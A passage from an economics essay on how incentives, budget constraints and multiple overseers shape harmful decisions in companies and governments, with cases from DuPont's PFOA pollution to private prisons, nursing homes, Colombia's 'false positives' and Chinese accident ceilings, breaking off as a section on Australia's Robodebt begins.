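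Economists seldom see the calculations behind a harmful decision, but lawsuits uncovered thousands of internal documents from the chemical company DuPont. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses them to reconstruct one such decision. At a plant in West Virginia, DuPont made Teflon using PFOA, a toxic chemical that does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. People inside the company knew this by 1984. That year they also learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water of nearby communities, after employees quietly collected samples from taps and public fountains.

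In May 1984, DuPont's executives met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and build an incinerator to reduce the emissions, or keep using it without one. They understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping. They chose to continue without an incinerator, and DuPont then more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated each part of the decision in money. They converted later sums into their value in 1984, because a company can cover a bill due in 30 years by investing a much smaller amount today.

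| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from continuing to use PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of people living nearby | $369 million |
| Legal costs that DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The health figure covers six diseases among 70,000 people in the nearest water districts, including 21 extra cases of kidney cancer for each year of exposure. Each life is valued at $3.6 million. The figure is deliberately low because it leaves out environmental damage, the suffering caused by illness, and everyone who lived further away.

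The incinerator would have been worth much more to society than it cost. Stopping production was much harder to justify on these figures, because the profits exceeded the estimated cost to health, although that estimate was too low. Someone who compared only stopping production with continuing to pollute could have concluded that Teflon was worth the illness, but DuPont could have kept making Teflon and prevented much of the illness for less than $19 million.

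The shareholders' sum looks different. In Shapira and Zingales's model, polluting pays if

B > π(L + R)

where B is the benefit to the company, π is the probability of detection, L is the legal cost if that happens and R is the business lost through a damaged reputation. For the choice about the incinerator, B is the $18.8 million saved by not building it. L is about $100 million, and Shapira and Zingales set R to zero for simplicity. Going without the incinerator therefore paid as long as the chance of detection was below about 19 per cent.

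DuPont in fact paid more than $1 billion, including $670 million in 2017 to settle some 3,500 lawsuits. The sum shrinks to $100 million because it arrived so late. If everything had come ten years earlier, Shapira and Zingales calculate, it would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have paid only if the chance of detection was below 7.4 per cent. (They also say that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984, which undersells their own point. At their discount rate of 9.8 per cent, it was worth about $46 million. Roughly two-thirds of the $100 million comes from settlements in the mid-2000s.)

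Would the executives have put the chance below 19 per cent? Shapira and Zingales think so, because the plaintiffs needed a run of luck:

- Their lawyer had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew what to look for.
- DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them.
- West Virginia had just begun to let people who were exposed to a toxin claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
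- The plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a huge health study, which linked PFOA to the six diseases.

Four independent events with a 50 per cent chance each would all happen about 6 per cent of the time.

I think this is the weakest part of the calculation, because those events are one way DuPont could have lost, and there may have been others. Nobody knows what odds the executives had in mind, or whether they thought in terms of odds. The memo of the meeting records a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, and it omits key findings.

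The 19 per cent figure, however, assumes that the incinerator would have removed the whole liability. DuPont had been releasing PFOA since 1951, so some liability would have remained. If the incinerator had saved only half of the $100 million, the chance of detection would have had to be above about 38 per cent for it to pay for itself.

DuPont took more care with its own employees than with the people who lived nearby. When evidence emerged in 1981 that PFOA might cause birth defects, it moved women out of the unit that used the chemical. It also set strict exposure limits for staff, but it did not alert nearby residents. This is roughly what one would expect of a company that addresses harms when it is likely to have to pay for them.

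Company law did not stop DuPont from spending $1 million a year on an incinerator. The product brought in at least $100 million a year, and DuPont insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so the business judgment rule would have protected directors who approved the expense.

Friedman's doctrine doesn't excuse the decision either, because he ruled out deception and DuPont concealed what it knew. But he also relied on governments to write the rules, and DuPont had helped shape the 1976 law on toxic substances. That law let companies keep using existing chemicals, including PFOA, unless the regulator had evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of the evidence.

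Shapira and Zingales doubt that a shareholder vote of the kind Hart and Zingales propose would have worked at DuPont in 1984. Many people would give up about $1,900, the cost to someone who owned a ten-thousandth of the company, to prevent much of a $369 million harm. But DuPont had one large shareholder with a great deal of money at stake, and the executives would probably not have told the other shareholders what they knew.

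### Budgets that do not depend on customers

A public body can survive without selling anything. Governments collect taxes from people whether or not they want what the taxes buy, and can borrow against future taxes. This is how they pay for flood defences and for vaccinating people who have no money. It also means that a harmful policy can continue without making a profit. The camps in which the US government held Japanese Americans cost far more than they brought in, but the government didn't have to close them for that reason.

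Governments do face financial limits. Friedman stressed the constitutional controls on taxing and spending. Lenders can charge higher interest, and a government that prints money to pay its bills risks inflation. But these limits mostly apply to the budget as a whole. A cruel programme that takes a thousandth of the budget can run for decades without a lender noticing. An agency must stay within the budget the legislature gives it, but in Niskanen's model, an agency paid a lump sum can use the surplus on its most valuable work to cover losses on the rest.

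The Hungarian economist János Kornai distinguished between hard and soft budget constraints. An organisation has a hard budget constraint if it must cut back or close when it loses money, and a soft one if it can expect somebody else to cover its losses. Kornai developed the idea by studying state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could hope for subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or permission to charge more. A manager who expects the ministry to rescue his firm has less reason to watch his costs or turn down a doubtful investment, even in years when the firm needs no rescue. A loss-making state smelter can also go on poisoning a valley long after a private owner would have run out of money.

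The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained in 1995 why ministries find it hard to refuse state firms more money. Suppose a state shipyard spends 10 on a new dock that will be worth 14 when finished, then reports that it needs another 10 to complete it. The ministry would not have agreed at the start to pay 20 for a dock worth 14. But the first 10 is already spent, and another 10 will now produce a dock worth 14, so the ministry pays. A manager who foresees this has good reason to keep quiet about the full cost at the start.

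Private companies can have soft budgets too. In 2008, the US government rescued the insurer AIG and several large banks because it feared that their collapse would bring down others. A bank that expects a rescue can take bigger risks, since its shareholders keep the gains and taxpayers bear part of the losses. Some public bodies, by contrast, have hard budgets. The city of Detroit could not print money or find anyone willing to cover its debts, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2013.

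## How strongly each institution rewards its goal

People in an organisation respond to what they personally gain or lose. If the owner of a small furniture workshop saves $1,000 on timber, she keeps the $1,000. If a purchasing officer at a ministry saves $1,000 on desks, he gets his usual salary and perhaps, some years later, a slightly better chance of promotion. Economists use "the power of incentives" to mean the share of a measured result that comes back to the person who produced it, as pay, promotion or the loss of a job. The workshop owner has high-powered incentives and the purchasing officer has low-powered ones.

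Governments usually reward results less strongly than companies do, and critics often blame this for slow and expensive public services. But strong rewards also do damage when the result people can measure differs from the one they want.

### Why employers often avoid strong rewards

Nobody can pay teachers according to how well their pupils learn to think, so bonus schemes reward a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for the real goal. The proxy is usually test scores. Critics say that teachers will drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, writing and speech. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when the critics are right.

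Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The head asks her to spend 20 hours on arithmetic, which the annual test covers, and 20 on essays and discussion, which it doesn't, and she agrees. Then the head adds a bonus for test scores. Only arithmetic now earns her extra money, so she shifts hours to it, and if all hours are equally tiring, she shifts all of them. She would keep doing both only if an extra hour of each paid the same. Since the head can't measure essays and discussion, and so can't pay a bonus for them, the only way to keep her doing both is to pay no bonus for arithmetic either.

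Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best contract of this kind if the unmeasured task is essential and people will do some work without a bonus. Economists had usually explained weak rewards by workers' dislike of risk, since a bonus makes pay depend partly on luck. In this model a fixed wage is best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for one person's attention. If teaching arithmetic made it easier to teach clear thinking, a bonus for test scores would encourage both. An employer can also separate the tasks, paying one person a bonus for the measurable work and another a salary for the rest.

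Employers can use rules where they can't use rewards. A company can let a salesman on commission make personal calls at work, because every wasted hour costs him money. It has more reason to ban personal calls for a clerk on a fixed wage. This may partly explain why public managers report much tighter rules on personnel and purchasing than business managers do.

Companies use weak rewards too. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, which run some restaurants and franchise others. A franchisee pays the chain at most 10 per cent of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of an almost identical chain-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus. Unlike a salaried manager with a large sales bonus, the franchisee would also own much of the restaurant's long-term value, so she has a reason to look after the kitchen and the restaurant's reputation even when extra sales pay well.

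### A model of cost cutting

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used similar reasoning to ask when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. The answer depends on non-contractible quality, meaning the features of a service that matter but cannot be written into an enforceable contract. A prison contract can specify the number of meals and their calories, but it is much harder to specify when a guard may hit a prisoner. The American accreditation standard they examined allowed force for purposes such as self-defence and preventing escapes, but "only as a last resort", which leaves much to the guard's judgment.

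In the model, a manager puts effort *e* into finding ways to cut costs. This effort costs him *e*, saves c(e) and lowers quality by b(e), all measured in money. The manager and the government can both see what has happened, but neither could prove it in court.

The best level of effort for society makes c(e) − b(e) − e as large as possible. Write c′(e) for the extra saving from a little more effort and b′(e) for the extra harm to quality. The manager should then continue until

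c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

because beyond that point another dollar's worth of effort brings in less than a dollar after subtracting the harm.

A private contractor who controls the prison can cut costs without anyone's permission. He keeps the savings, c(e), and pays for his effort, e, but ignores the harm to quality, b(e). He therefore cuts too much, stopping only when c′(e) = 1, where another dollar of effort saves just one dollar.

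A public employee needs the government's approval to carry out a cost-cutting idea. The government cares about quality, so they bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e), which is the savings minus the loss in quality. Hart and colleagues assume that the employee gets half of this gain, or less if the government could replace him and still use part of his idea. He makes all the effort but receives at most half the gain, so he does too little to cut costs.

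As an example with invented numbers, suppose c(e) = 4√e and b(e) = e, and the public employee receives half of the net gain. The last column shows the savings minus the lost quality and the cost of the effort.

| | Effort | Costs saved | Quality lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Private contractor | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Public employee | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

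The contractor saves three times as much as the public employee. He gains 4, net of his effort, but quality falls by 4, so society gains nothing. The government can take some of his gain by offering a lower price for the contract, but that only moves money between them. The public employee makes less effort but still achieves nearly 90 per cent of the best possible gain, because the first savings are large and do little harm.

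The ranking reverses when cost cutting barely affects quality. If b(e) is a tenth of *e*, the contractor still chooses an effort of 4, but the net gain is 3.6, close to the best possible 3.64. The public employee's effort rises to 0.91 and the net gain to 2.81. With these savings, the two arrangements produce the same net gain when each unit of effort causes about 0.41 units of harm.

Managers can also look for ways to improve quality. The contractor needs the government's agreement to get a higher price for an improvement, so he expects half of the benefit. The public employee expects half at most. Both therefore put too little effort into quality, but the contractor puts in at least as much as the employee. His extra effort can make up for a lot of harmful cost cutting. Suppose an effort of *i* improves quality by 4√i, and the government could carry out half of the public employee's ideas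 without him, which leaves him a quarter of the gain from any idea. In the original example, with b(e) = e, the contractor's cost cutting still adds nothing, but the total gain he produces is now 3, close to the employee's 3.03.

In the model, private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues think that contractors should collect rubbish, where a badly trained crew does little harm, and build weapons, where invention matters and a government can test what it buys. They think the case for public prisons is fairly strong.

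One example is an immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, run by the company ESMOR. ESMOR had won the contract by bidding well below a competitor, partly by assuming lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers it should hire, but the company still hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

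A state evaluation in Tennessee rated one private and two public prisons as very good overall, but over 15 months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 in the public ones. The evaluators thought the prisons might have recorded injuries differently, and three prisons are too few to support a general conclusion.

The model assumes that the government cares about the public and notices what its staff are doing. But at the New Jersey centre, ESMOR broke the contract's training requirements and the immigration service failed to enforce them. Officials with weak incentives may be poor supervisors of a contractor with strong incentives. Hart and colleagues also consider self-interested politicians. Those who take bribes will privatise too much, because a contractor can pay more for a secure contract than a prison governor can pay for a job he may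 lose. Those who reward supporters with public jobs will privatise too little.

Competition can remove the contractor's bias if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, because he then loses money when he lets quality fall. Parents may be able to judge schools and switch between them, though critics fear that private schools would turn away children who are expensive to teach. Patients often can't tell whether a hospital has left out something they needed, and prisoners can't choose another prison.

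### Why governments can keep rewards weak

Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2003) argue in *Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments* that companies, too, can offer weak rewards where these work better, but only up to a point. A teacher who sells her lessons directly to parents has a strong incentive to inflate her pupils' scores. If she joins a school, parents find it harder to tell her work from her colleagues', so she gains less by inflating them. But the school's owner still keeps the profit, so he will be tempted to reward the teachers who make the school look good. Similarly, a shop may advertise that its sales staff don't work on commission but still promote whoever sells the most.

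Politicians like to look good as well. Acemoglu and colleagues think the pressure on them is weaker because public agencies, as Tirole also noted, often have no rival to be compared with. An education minister therefore gets less credit for higher scores than the owner of a private school would, so she has less reason to push her staff to produce them. (Having many masters who want different things also weakens the rewards.)

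Several studies examine the effects of stronger rewards in schools. In a randomised trial in rural Kenya, pupils scored higher while their teachers could earn prizes for test results, but lost the gains after the scheme ended. The teachers were absent as often as before, set no more homework and taught in the same way, but they held more sessions to prepare for the test. In Chicago, stronger incentives raised scores on the tests tied to them, without comparable gains on state exams, and more teachers cheated. School districts in Virginia put more calories into lunches on the days of important tests.

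Weak rewards also cause problems. Before the Kenyan trial, teachers were absent about a fifth of the time, and a private school that paid teachers for attendance might well have done better.

The argument also explains only why a government may find it easier to keep rewards weak. A government can create the missing comparison by publishing league tables of schools or ranking its provinces. British governments published school league tables, and results improved more on British exams than on international ones.

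### Nursing homes, prisons and hospitals

American nursing homes are a good place to study the effects of stronger rewards. Government programmes provide about 75 per cent of the average home's revenue and pay a fixed amount per patient per day, whatever the quality of care. Many patients are too ill to compare homes and tend to go to the nearest one.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied what happens when private equity funds buy nursing homes in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021). These funds buy companies mainly with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. The fund's managers typically receive 20 per cent of the increase in a company's value, so they gain a lot by raising profits quickly. The study covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that funds bought. It also covered 4.2 million patients on short stays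 paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

The nursing homes admitted healthier patients after a fund bought them, so a simple comparison of death rates would hide any harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the distance from each patient's house to different nursing homes. Patients who live nearer to a fund-owned home are more likely to go there, and their distance from it should be unrelated to how ill they are.

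By this method, going to a fund-owned home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by 11 per cent. About one patient in six died in that period anyway, so the increase amounts to nearly two extra deaths per 100 patients. When distance was ignored, the estimated increase was only about 2 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the distance method.

The details look much like harmful cost cutting. Nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, moving and feeding, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do the most medical work, and seem to have maintained the quality of care for the sickest patients. Most of the extra deaths were among lower-risk patients. Interest payments more than tripled, so debt may have added to the pressure from the managers' rewards.

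Every home in the study was run for profit both before and after the purchase, so Gupta and colleagues compared strong rewards for profit with stronger ones. Their results don't show how public nursing homes would have done. Earlier studies were less negative. A study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence that quality fell, though it didn't examine deaths. Another found that private equity improved staffing where homes faced more competition and worsened it where they faced little, which is roughly what Hart and colleagues would have predicted.

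Prisons allow a more direct comparison between public and private providers. Mississippi paid its private prisons a daily rate for each occupied bed and required them to cost at least 10 per cent less than public ones. Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, examined 26,593 sentences that began between 1996 and 2004. Prisoners in private prisons had longer sentences to begin with, so she used the dates when private prisons opened, expanded or closed. A man whose sentence spanned the opening of a large private prison was more likely to go there than a similar man sentenced at another time.

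Mukherjee estimated that prisoners sent to private prisons served about 90 extra days. Another of her estimates puts the effect at 4.8 per cent of the sentence, or about 65 days for the average prisoner there. She reckons that the extra time cancels half of the money the state saved. If the figure is 90 days, it could cancel nearly all of a 10 per cent saving, because 90 days is more than 9 per cent of the 2.65 years these prisoners served on average.

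A parole board of state employees decided when to release prisoners, but it considered their conduct, and the prison's staff recorded the violations. About 46 per cent of prisoners in private prisons had at least one violation on record, compared with 18 per cent in public prisons. Mukherjee still found a gap of 9 to 14 percentage points after adjusting for the differences she could observe between the two groups.

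A prison that earns money from each occupied bed has an obvious motive to write prisoners up for violations. A more innocent explanation is that private prisons may have had fewer guards and more fights, or may have recorded violations that public guards ignored. Mukherjee notes that public prisons may also have a motive to keep beds full, because their budgets and jobs depend on the number of prisoners. She found no clear effect on whether people committed new felonies within three years, but her estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

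The most striking result in favour of public provision comes from hospitals. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs its own hospitals and funds them mainly according to the needs of enrolled veterans, while private hospitals mostly charge for each service. Veterans aged 65 and over can use either.

Sicker veterans tend to choose the VA, which distorts simple comparisons with other hospitals. *Is There a VA Advantage?* (Chan, Card and Taylor, 2022) addresses this problem by using 401,319 emergency ambulance rides between 2001 and 2014. Some ambulance companies take veterans to VA hospitals more often than others, and which company answers a call is largely random. Among otherwise similar veterans in the same postal area, those who went to a VA hospital because of the ambulance company were 4.5 percentage points (plausibly between 1.1 and 8.0) less likely to die within 28 days, a reduction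 of 46 per cent. Their care also cost 21 per cent less over the same period.

A good part of the VA's advantage in patient survival seems to have come from doctors knowing their patients' histories, which a private hospital could copy. VA hospitals had shared electronic records since the 1990s, long before most private hospitals had anything similar. Chan and colleagues studied whether veterans who used only private hospitals did better at the one they had visited most. Going to that hospital made almost no difference before government reforms encouraged shared records and coordinated care, but after 2010 it reduced deaths by about 1.9 percentage points. The VA's advantage doesn't establish that patients live longer when nobody makes money from treating them, since most private hospitals have no shareholders to please either. Fewer than a third of American hospitals are run for profit.

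The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of care. *Outcomes of Veterans Treated in Veterans Affairs Hospitals vs Non–Veterans Affairs Hospitals* (2023) compared six common conditions and found lower mortality in VA hospitals for two of them, heart failure (among older patients) and stroke. Hospital stays at the VA mostly cost more. Chan and colleagues also mention a study of military mothers who gave birth in different hospitals because they had moved between deliveries. Private hospitals spent more on them, but the mothers had fewer complications there.

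### When the state offers strong rewards

These comparisons don't separate the effect of ownership from the effect of stronger rewards, because private ownership usually comes with stronger rewards. In the model, a private contractor, unlike a public employee, keeps everything he saves and doesn't have to take the lost quality into account.

The numerical example can separate the effect of a strong reward from the effect of neglecting harm. Suppose a manager keeps half of the costs he saves and may ignore quality. He stops when c′(e)/2 = 1, at an effort of 1, which happens to be the best level. A manager who keeps all the savings but has the lost quality deducted from his pay also chooses 1. The large loss appears only when a strong reward and a neglected harm occur together, and neither requires a private owner. If this is right, states that strongly reward performance on a bad measure should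 cause the same kind of harm.

Colombia's government under President Álvaro Uribe rewarded soldiers between 2003 and 2008 for killing left-wing guerrillas, with whom the country had long been at war. Soldiers murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives". According to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, there may have been as many as 5,000.

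Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, studied these killings across Colombian municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using records a Jesuit organisation compiled from clergy, other local reports and newspapers. They expected colonels to respond more strongly to the incentives than generals, because promotion from colonel to general is difficult in the Colombian army. They also expected more murders where courts were too weak to investigate.

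The data fitted both expectations. During the years of strong rewards, false positives rose more in municipalities where colonels led a larger share of the brigades and where the courts were weaker. Killings of real guerrillas fell in the same period, so the murders were not simply a by-product of heavier fighting. Where more colonels were in command, the courts also got worse and security did not noticeably improve. The murders declined after the press exposed them in 2008.

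Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates do not prove cause and effect, since something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. But false positives had not been rising faster in those places beforehand, and the differences disappeared when the scandal broke, so the rewards probably played some part.

The Colombian army had no shareholders and sold nothing. A unit that killed a man could also report who he was, so soldiers certified their own results. Like the government in Hart and colleagues' model, the courts could have insisted on counting the harm, but where the courts were weak, nobody did.

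The US army made a similar mistake in Vietnam, where officers needed high body counts for promotion. One soldier recalled that men in his unit got three days' leave for a confirmed kill. Another described a rule of thumb that any dead Vietnamese person counted as an enemy fighter.

Strong rewards can work in government. Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies from developing countries in which stronger incentives for public employees generally worked, mostly where someone was also monitoring the employees. A Chinese programme falls between these successes and the Colombian case.

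In 2004, the Chinese government began setting each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling risked being passed over for promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. They found that the number of provinces dropped sharply just above the ceiling. Nobody can control accidents precisely enough to produce such a drop by making roads and factories safer, which suggests that officials were adjusting the figures.

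Some of the improvement may still have been real. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also rewarded city officials for safety, and those officials were better placed to inspect a factory or close a dangerous road. But they could also suppress death certificates more easily, so the larger fall doesn't show how many lives the programme saved. Fisman and Wang found no sign that officials also reported extra deaths in good years to get a higher ceiling for the next year.

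The Chinese officials could cheat more easily than the Colombian soldiers, who had to produce a body to raise their count. An official who was two deaths over his ceiling in December could leave two out of the report. This would hide a danger that somebody might otherwise have fixed, but it wouldn't kill anyone directly.

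## Conflicts inside each institution

The Colombian soldiers and the Chinese officials had superiors who wanted one number to change. Most people in government answer to several superiors who want different things. For example, the finance minister wants the head of a customs service to collect more duty, and the trade minister wants her to clear lorries quickly. A farming committee in parliament wants her to stop infested fruit, and the police want her to find drugs. Her inspectors may think some of these orders are impossible, and a judge may forbid her to open a particular parcel. As Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997) point out in *Common Agency and Coordination*, agencies formally answer to lawmakers, but courts, the media and interest groups influence them too.

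Companies also have internal conflicts. Suppose a bottling company owes its bank 100 and owns assets worth 100. It could put all of its assets into a new plant with an even chance of being worth 180 or nothing. The plant is worth 90 on average, so it is a bad investment for the company as a whole. But the shareholders, whose stake is now worth nothing, would gain 40 on average, while the bank's expected repayment would fall from 100 to 50. Managers and staff who would lose their jobs if the plant failed may side with the bank.

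People can often settle such quarrels with money. The bank can charge more interest, for example. It can also use the loan contract to forbid risky plants. Tirole adds that a company creates the conflict between its shareholders and creditors in a controlled way, by choosing how to finance itself. An agency's conflicts, by contrast, come largely from disagreements among citizens that nobody chose.

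### Many masters and weak rewards

The economist Avinash Dixit found that several masters who don't coordinate will reward an official more weakly than a single master would. The result appears in Dixit (1997), *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations*. The lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) derive it step by step.

Suppose first that the farming committee is the customs chief's only master. If she puts in effort x, she prevents x worth of damage from pests, give or take some luck with variance v. The effort costs her kx²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The committee gives her a fixed salary plus a share s of the damage she prevents. (Officials mostly earn promotion, praise or a public scolding, but the model treats these as money.)

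An extra unit of effort earns her s and costs her kx, so she chooses x = s/k. A larger share also exposes her to more luck, which costs her rvs²/2, where r measures how much she dislikes risk. The committee must set a salary that makes the job worth taking, so it ends up paying for both her effort and her risk. It therefore does best by maximising the damage prevented minus these two costs:

s/k − s²/(2k) − rvs²/2

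This is largest when 1/k − s/k − rvs = 0, which gives

s = 1/(1 + rkv)

If rkv is 0.5, her share is 0.67.

Now suppose the chief has n masters, who each value a different result but can reward or penalise her for every result. Let S be the total share she receives for stopping pests. The trade ministry doesn't care about pests, but it can profit from the farming committee's bonus. The bonus exposes her to bad luck, so she would accept less from the ministry in return for some insurance. The ministry therefore defends her in years when infested fruit gets through and does her fewer favours in years when she stops a lot of it.

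This insurance amounts to a negative share. Each extra bit of it spares her risk worth rvS. It also makes her work less than the other masters' rewards would justify, and the loss from this is the size of the insurance divided by k. The two balance when the ministry's share is −rkvS. By the same reasoning, the farming committee chooses a share of 1 − rkvS. Adding up the shares from all n masters gives S = 1 − nrkvS, so

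S = 1/(1 + nrkv)

With rkv at 0.5, the shares for stopping pests are:

| Number of masters | From the farming committee | From all the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.83 | −0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.92 | −0.75 | 0.17 |

As the number of masters grows, the farming committee offers a larger share and gets less effort for it. With four masters, the chief works half as hard at stopping pests as she would for one, and the same happens to drugs, duty and lorries. The masters as a group would be better off without the insurance, but the ministry that provides it doesn't bear the cost of the pests that get through. (*Incentives for Effort* explains the negative shares as a way to reduce the chief's effort and so her salary. Risk must be essential, though, because the negative shares vanish if r or v is zero.)

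Holmstrom and Milgrom explained weak rewards by tasks that nobody can measure, but Dixit's result holds even if everyone can measure everything. It depends instead on the masters being able to interfere with each other's rewards. If each could reward only the result it cared about, or if they agreed on a joint scheme, the share would go back to 0.67.

Extra masters can even strengthen rewards, as Carrasco (2010) shows in *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*. In his model, a firm builds two public projects, say a road and a bridge, and knows better than any regulator how cheaply it can build them. A single regulator tolerates some extra cost, because demanding low costs would leave a large windfall to an efficient firm. If each project has its own regulator, tolerating extra cost on the road reduces the windfall by less, because the firm shifts effort to the bridge.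 Both regulators therefore demand lower costs. Each regulator can pay only for its own project, so, unlike the trade ministry, neither can undercut the other's rewards.

### Dividing a government on purpose

Uncoordinated masters can do a lot of damage, yet governments don't tell every ministry to pursue the public good as a whole. Tirole, drawing on work with Mathias Dewatripont, gives two reasons why narrow and conflicting goals may be better.

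One concerns soft budgets. In the earlier example, a ministry paid a state shipyard another 10 to finish a dock that would be worth 14, and the shipyard's manager could count on getting the money. Suppose that only 8 of the 14 would come back to the state as money, and the rest would be benefits such as cheaper ferry tickets.

Tirole proposes letting a lenient transport ministry supervise the shipyard while early costs stay within budget, and handing control to a strict finance ministry if they don't. The finance ministry considers only money, so it stops the work rather than spend 10 to get back 8. This gives a manager who wants his dock finished a reason to keep early costs down. The transport ministry may even finish a dock that isn't quite worth completing, which rewards him for staying within budget.

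The minister responsible for a French state firm's industry was nominally in charge of the firm, but the finance ministry took much more control when the firm ran a large deficit. Similarly, a company that can't pay its debts may have to answer to its creditors instead of its shareholders.

Under this arrangement, the finance ministry will sometimes abandon a dock that is worth finishing. The arrangement also works only if the prime minister does not intervene. If he steps in each time to weigh all the costs and benefits, the manager is in the same position as before.

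Tirole's other reason concerns information. Courts don't ask one lawyer to argue for both sides, and he thinks governments have a similar reason to let a labour ministry speak for workers and an industry ministry for employers. Suppose a government will split some money equally between a northern and a southern hospital unless it finds good evidence for favouring one. It asks one official to look into both cases and rewards her only if her work changes the decision. Each search has a 60 per cent chance of finding something.

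If she investigates only the northern hospital, she has a 60 per cent chance of a reward. If she investigates both, she is rewarded only when exactly one search succeeds, because two successes cancel out. The chance of that is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 per cent. She would do twice the work for a smaller chance of a reward, so she stops after one search. Two officials, each rewarded when her own hospital wins, will both search if the reward is large enough.

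A government would need only one official if it could pay for evidence directly. But Tirole thinks voters often judge politicians by what they obtained rather than by the quality of their arguments.

Advocates also hide evidence. An environment ministry that finds that a pollution rule would be very expensive has little reason to mention it, and the government may then do nothing because it has no decisive evidence. Tirole's argument assumes that somebody makes the best decision once the evidence has been presented, and advocacy can help only those who have an advocate.

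### Does internal conflict protect outsiders?

An institution can't do much without its staff, who may object, leak information or refuse orders, and this gives people outside it some protection. In 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order, but the refusals had turned the dismissal into a national crisis, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

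The rules for replacing people who refuse can matter more than how brave they are. Suppose each of five officials would independently refuse a certain order four times out of five. If the order needs all five signatures, it has about one chance in 3,000 of going through. If the leader needs only one signature and can ask each official in turn, it has a 67 per cent chance. (Either way the leader needs somebody, which is one reason to think carefully about replacing staff with AI.)

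Officials sometimes refuse orders they would be paid to obey. An essay in The American Interest (2013) discusses political scientist John DiIulio's point that people in many of the best organisations perform well because of norms and habits, not economic incentives. People can also learn obedience from norms, so it matters a great deal which norms an agency has.

Answering to many masters may also make an institution less likely to harm outsiders, because it weakens the rewards its officials can earn. For example, a customs chief who could become a minister by seizing enough drugs might let her inspectors plant some. If she also answered to three other masters who weakened that reward, she would have less reason to allow it.

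However, more overseers can mean less oversight, a problem Gailmard (2009) examines in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*. Suppose an audit of the customs service would take time and favours that a committee values at 6, and would be worth 5 to each of two committees. Together they would gain 10 for an effort worth 6. But each committee soon learns whatever the other finds, so each waits for the other to act and neither does. This happens even though the committees in Gailmard's model agree about what the agency should do. Better auditing methods can make the problem worse, because each committee then has more to gain by waiting. At some levels of required effort, though, the committees do as much checking as they jointly want.

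A goal can also disappear because nobody inside the institution is responsible for it. The customs chief's four masters care about duty, lorries, fruit and drugs, and none of them represents a traveller whose suitcase the inspectors have ruined. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman show that if everyone is fully informed, rival masters and their common agent can reach an outcome that is efficient, but only for themselves. The traveller's loss doesn't count unless the agent happens to care about her.

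In *Reform for Sale*, Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) model interest groups that pay a politician to work for a reform. Groups on the same side rely on each other to pay, and a group drops out if the reform is worth less to it than the cost of motivating the politician. Many people who would each lose a little may therefore have no influence, even if their total loss is huge.

Even a senior advocate within an institution may lose. In 1942, Attorney General Francis Biddle opposed the mass removal of Japanese Americans from the west coast, but he gave way when Roosevelt sided with the army. DuPont's medical and legal departments also lost their argument over PFOA and, like Biddle, had no power to veto the decision.

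Cases that end in disaster are a biased sample, because a bad plan that is dropped when a lawyer objects rarely gets a public inquiry. These cases still help show how objections get lost.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, developed it to find overpayments going back to 2010–11 (*Robodebt Royal Commission*, a 2024 summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator). The government launched it in 2015, hoping to save billions of dollars.

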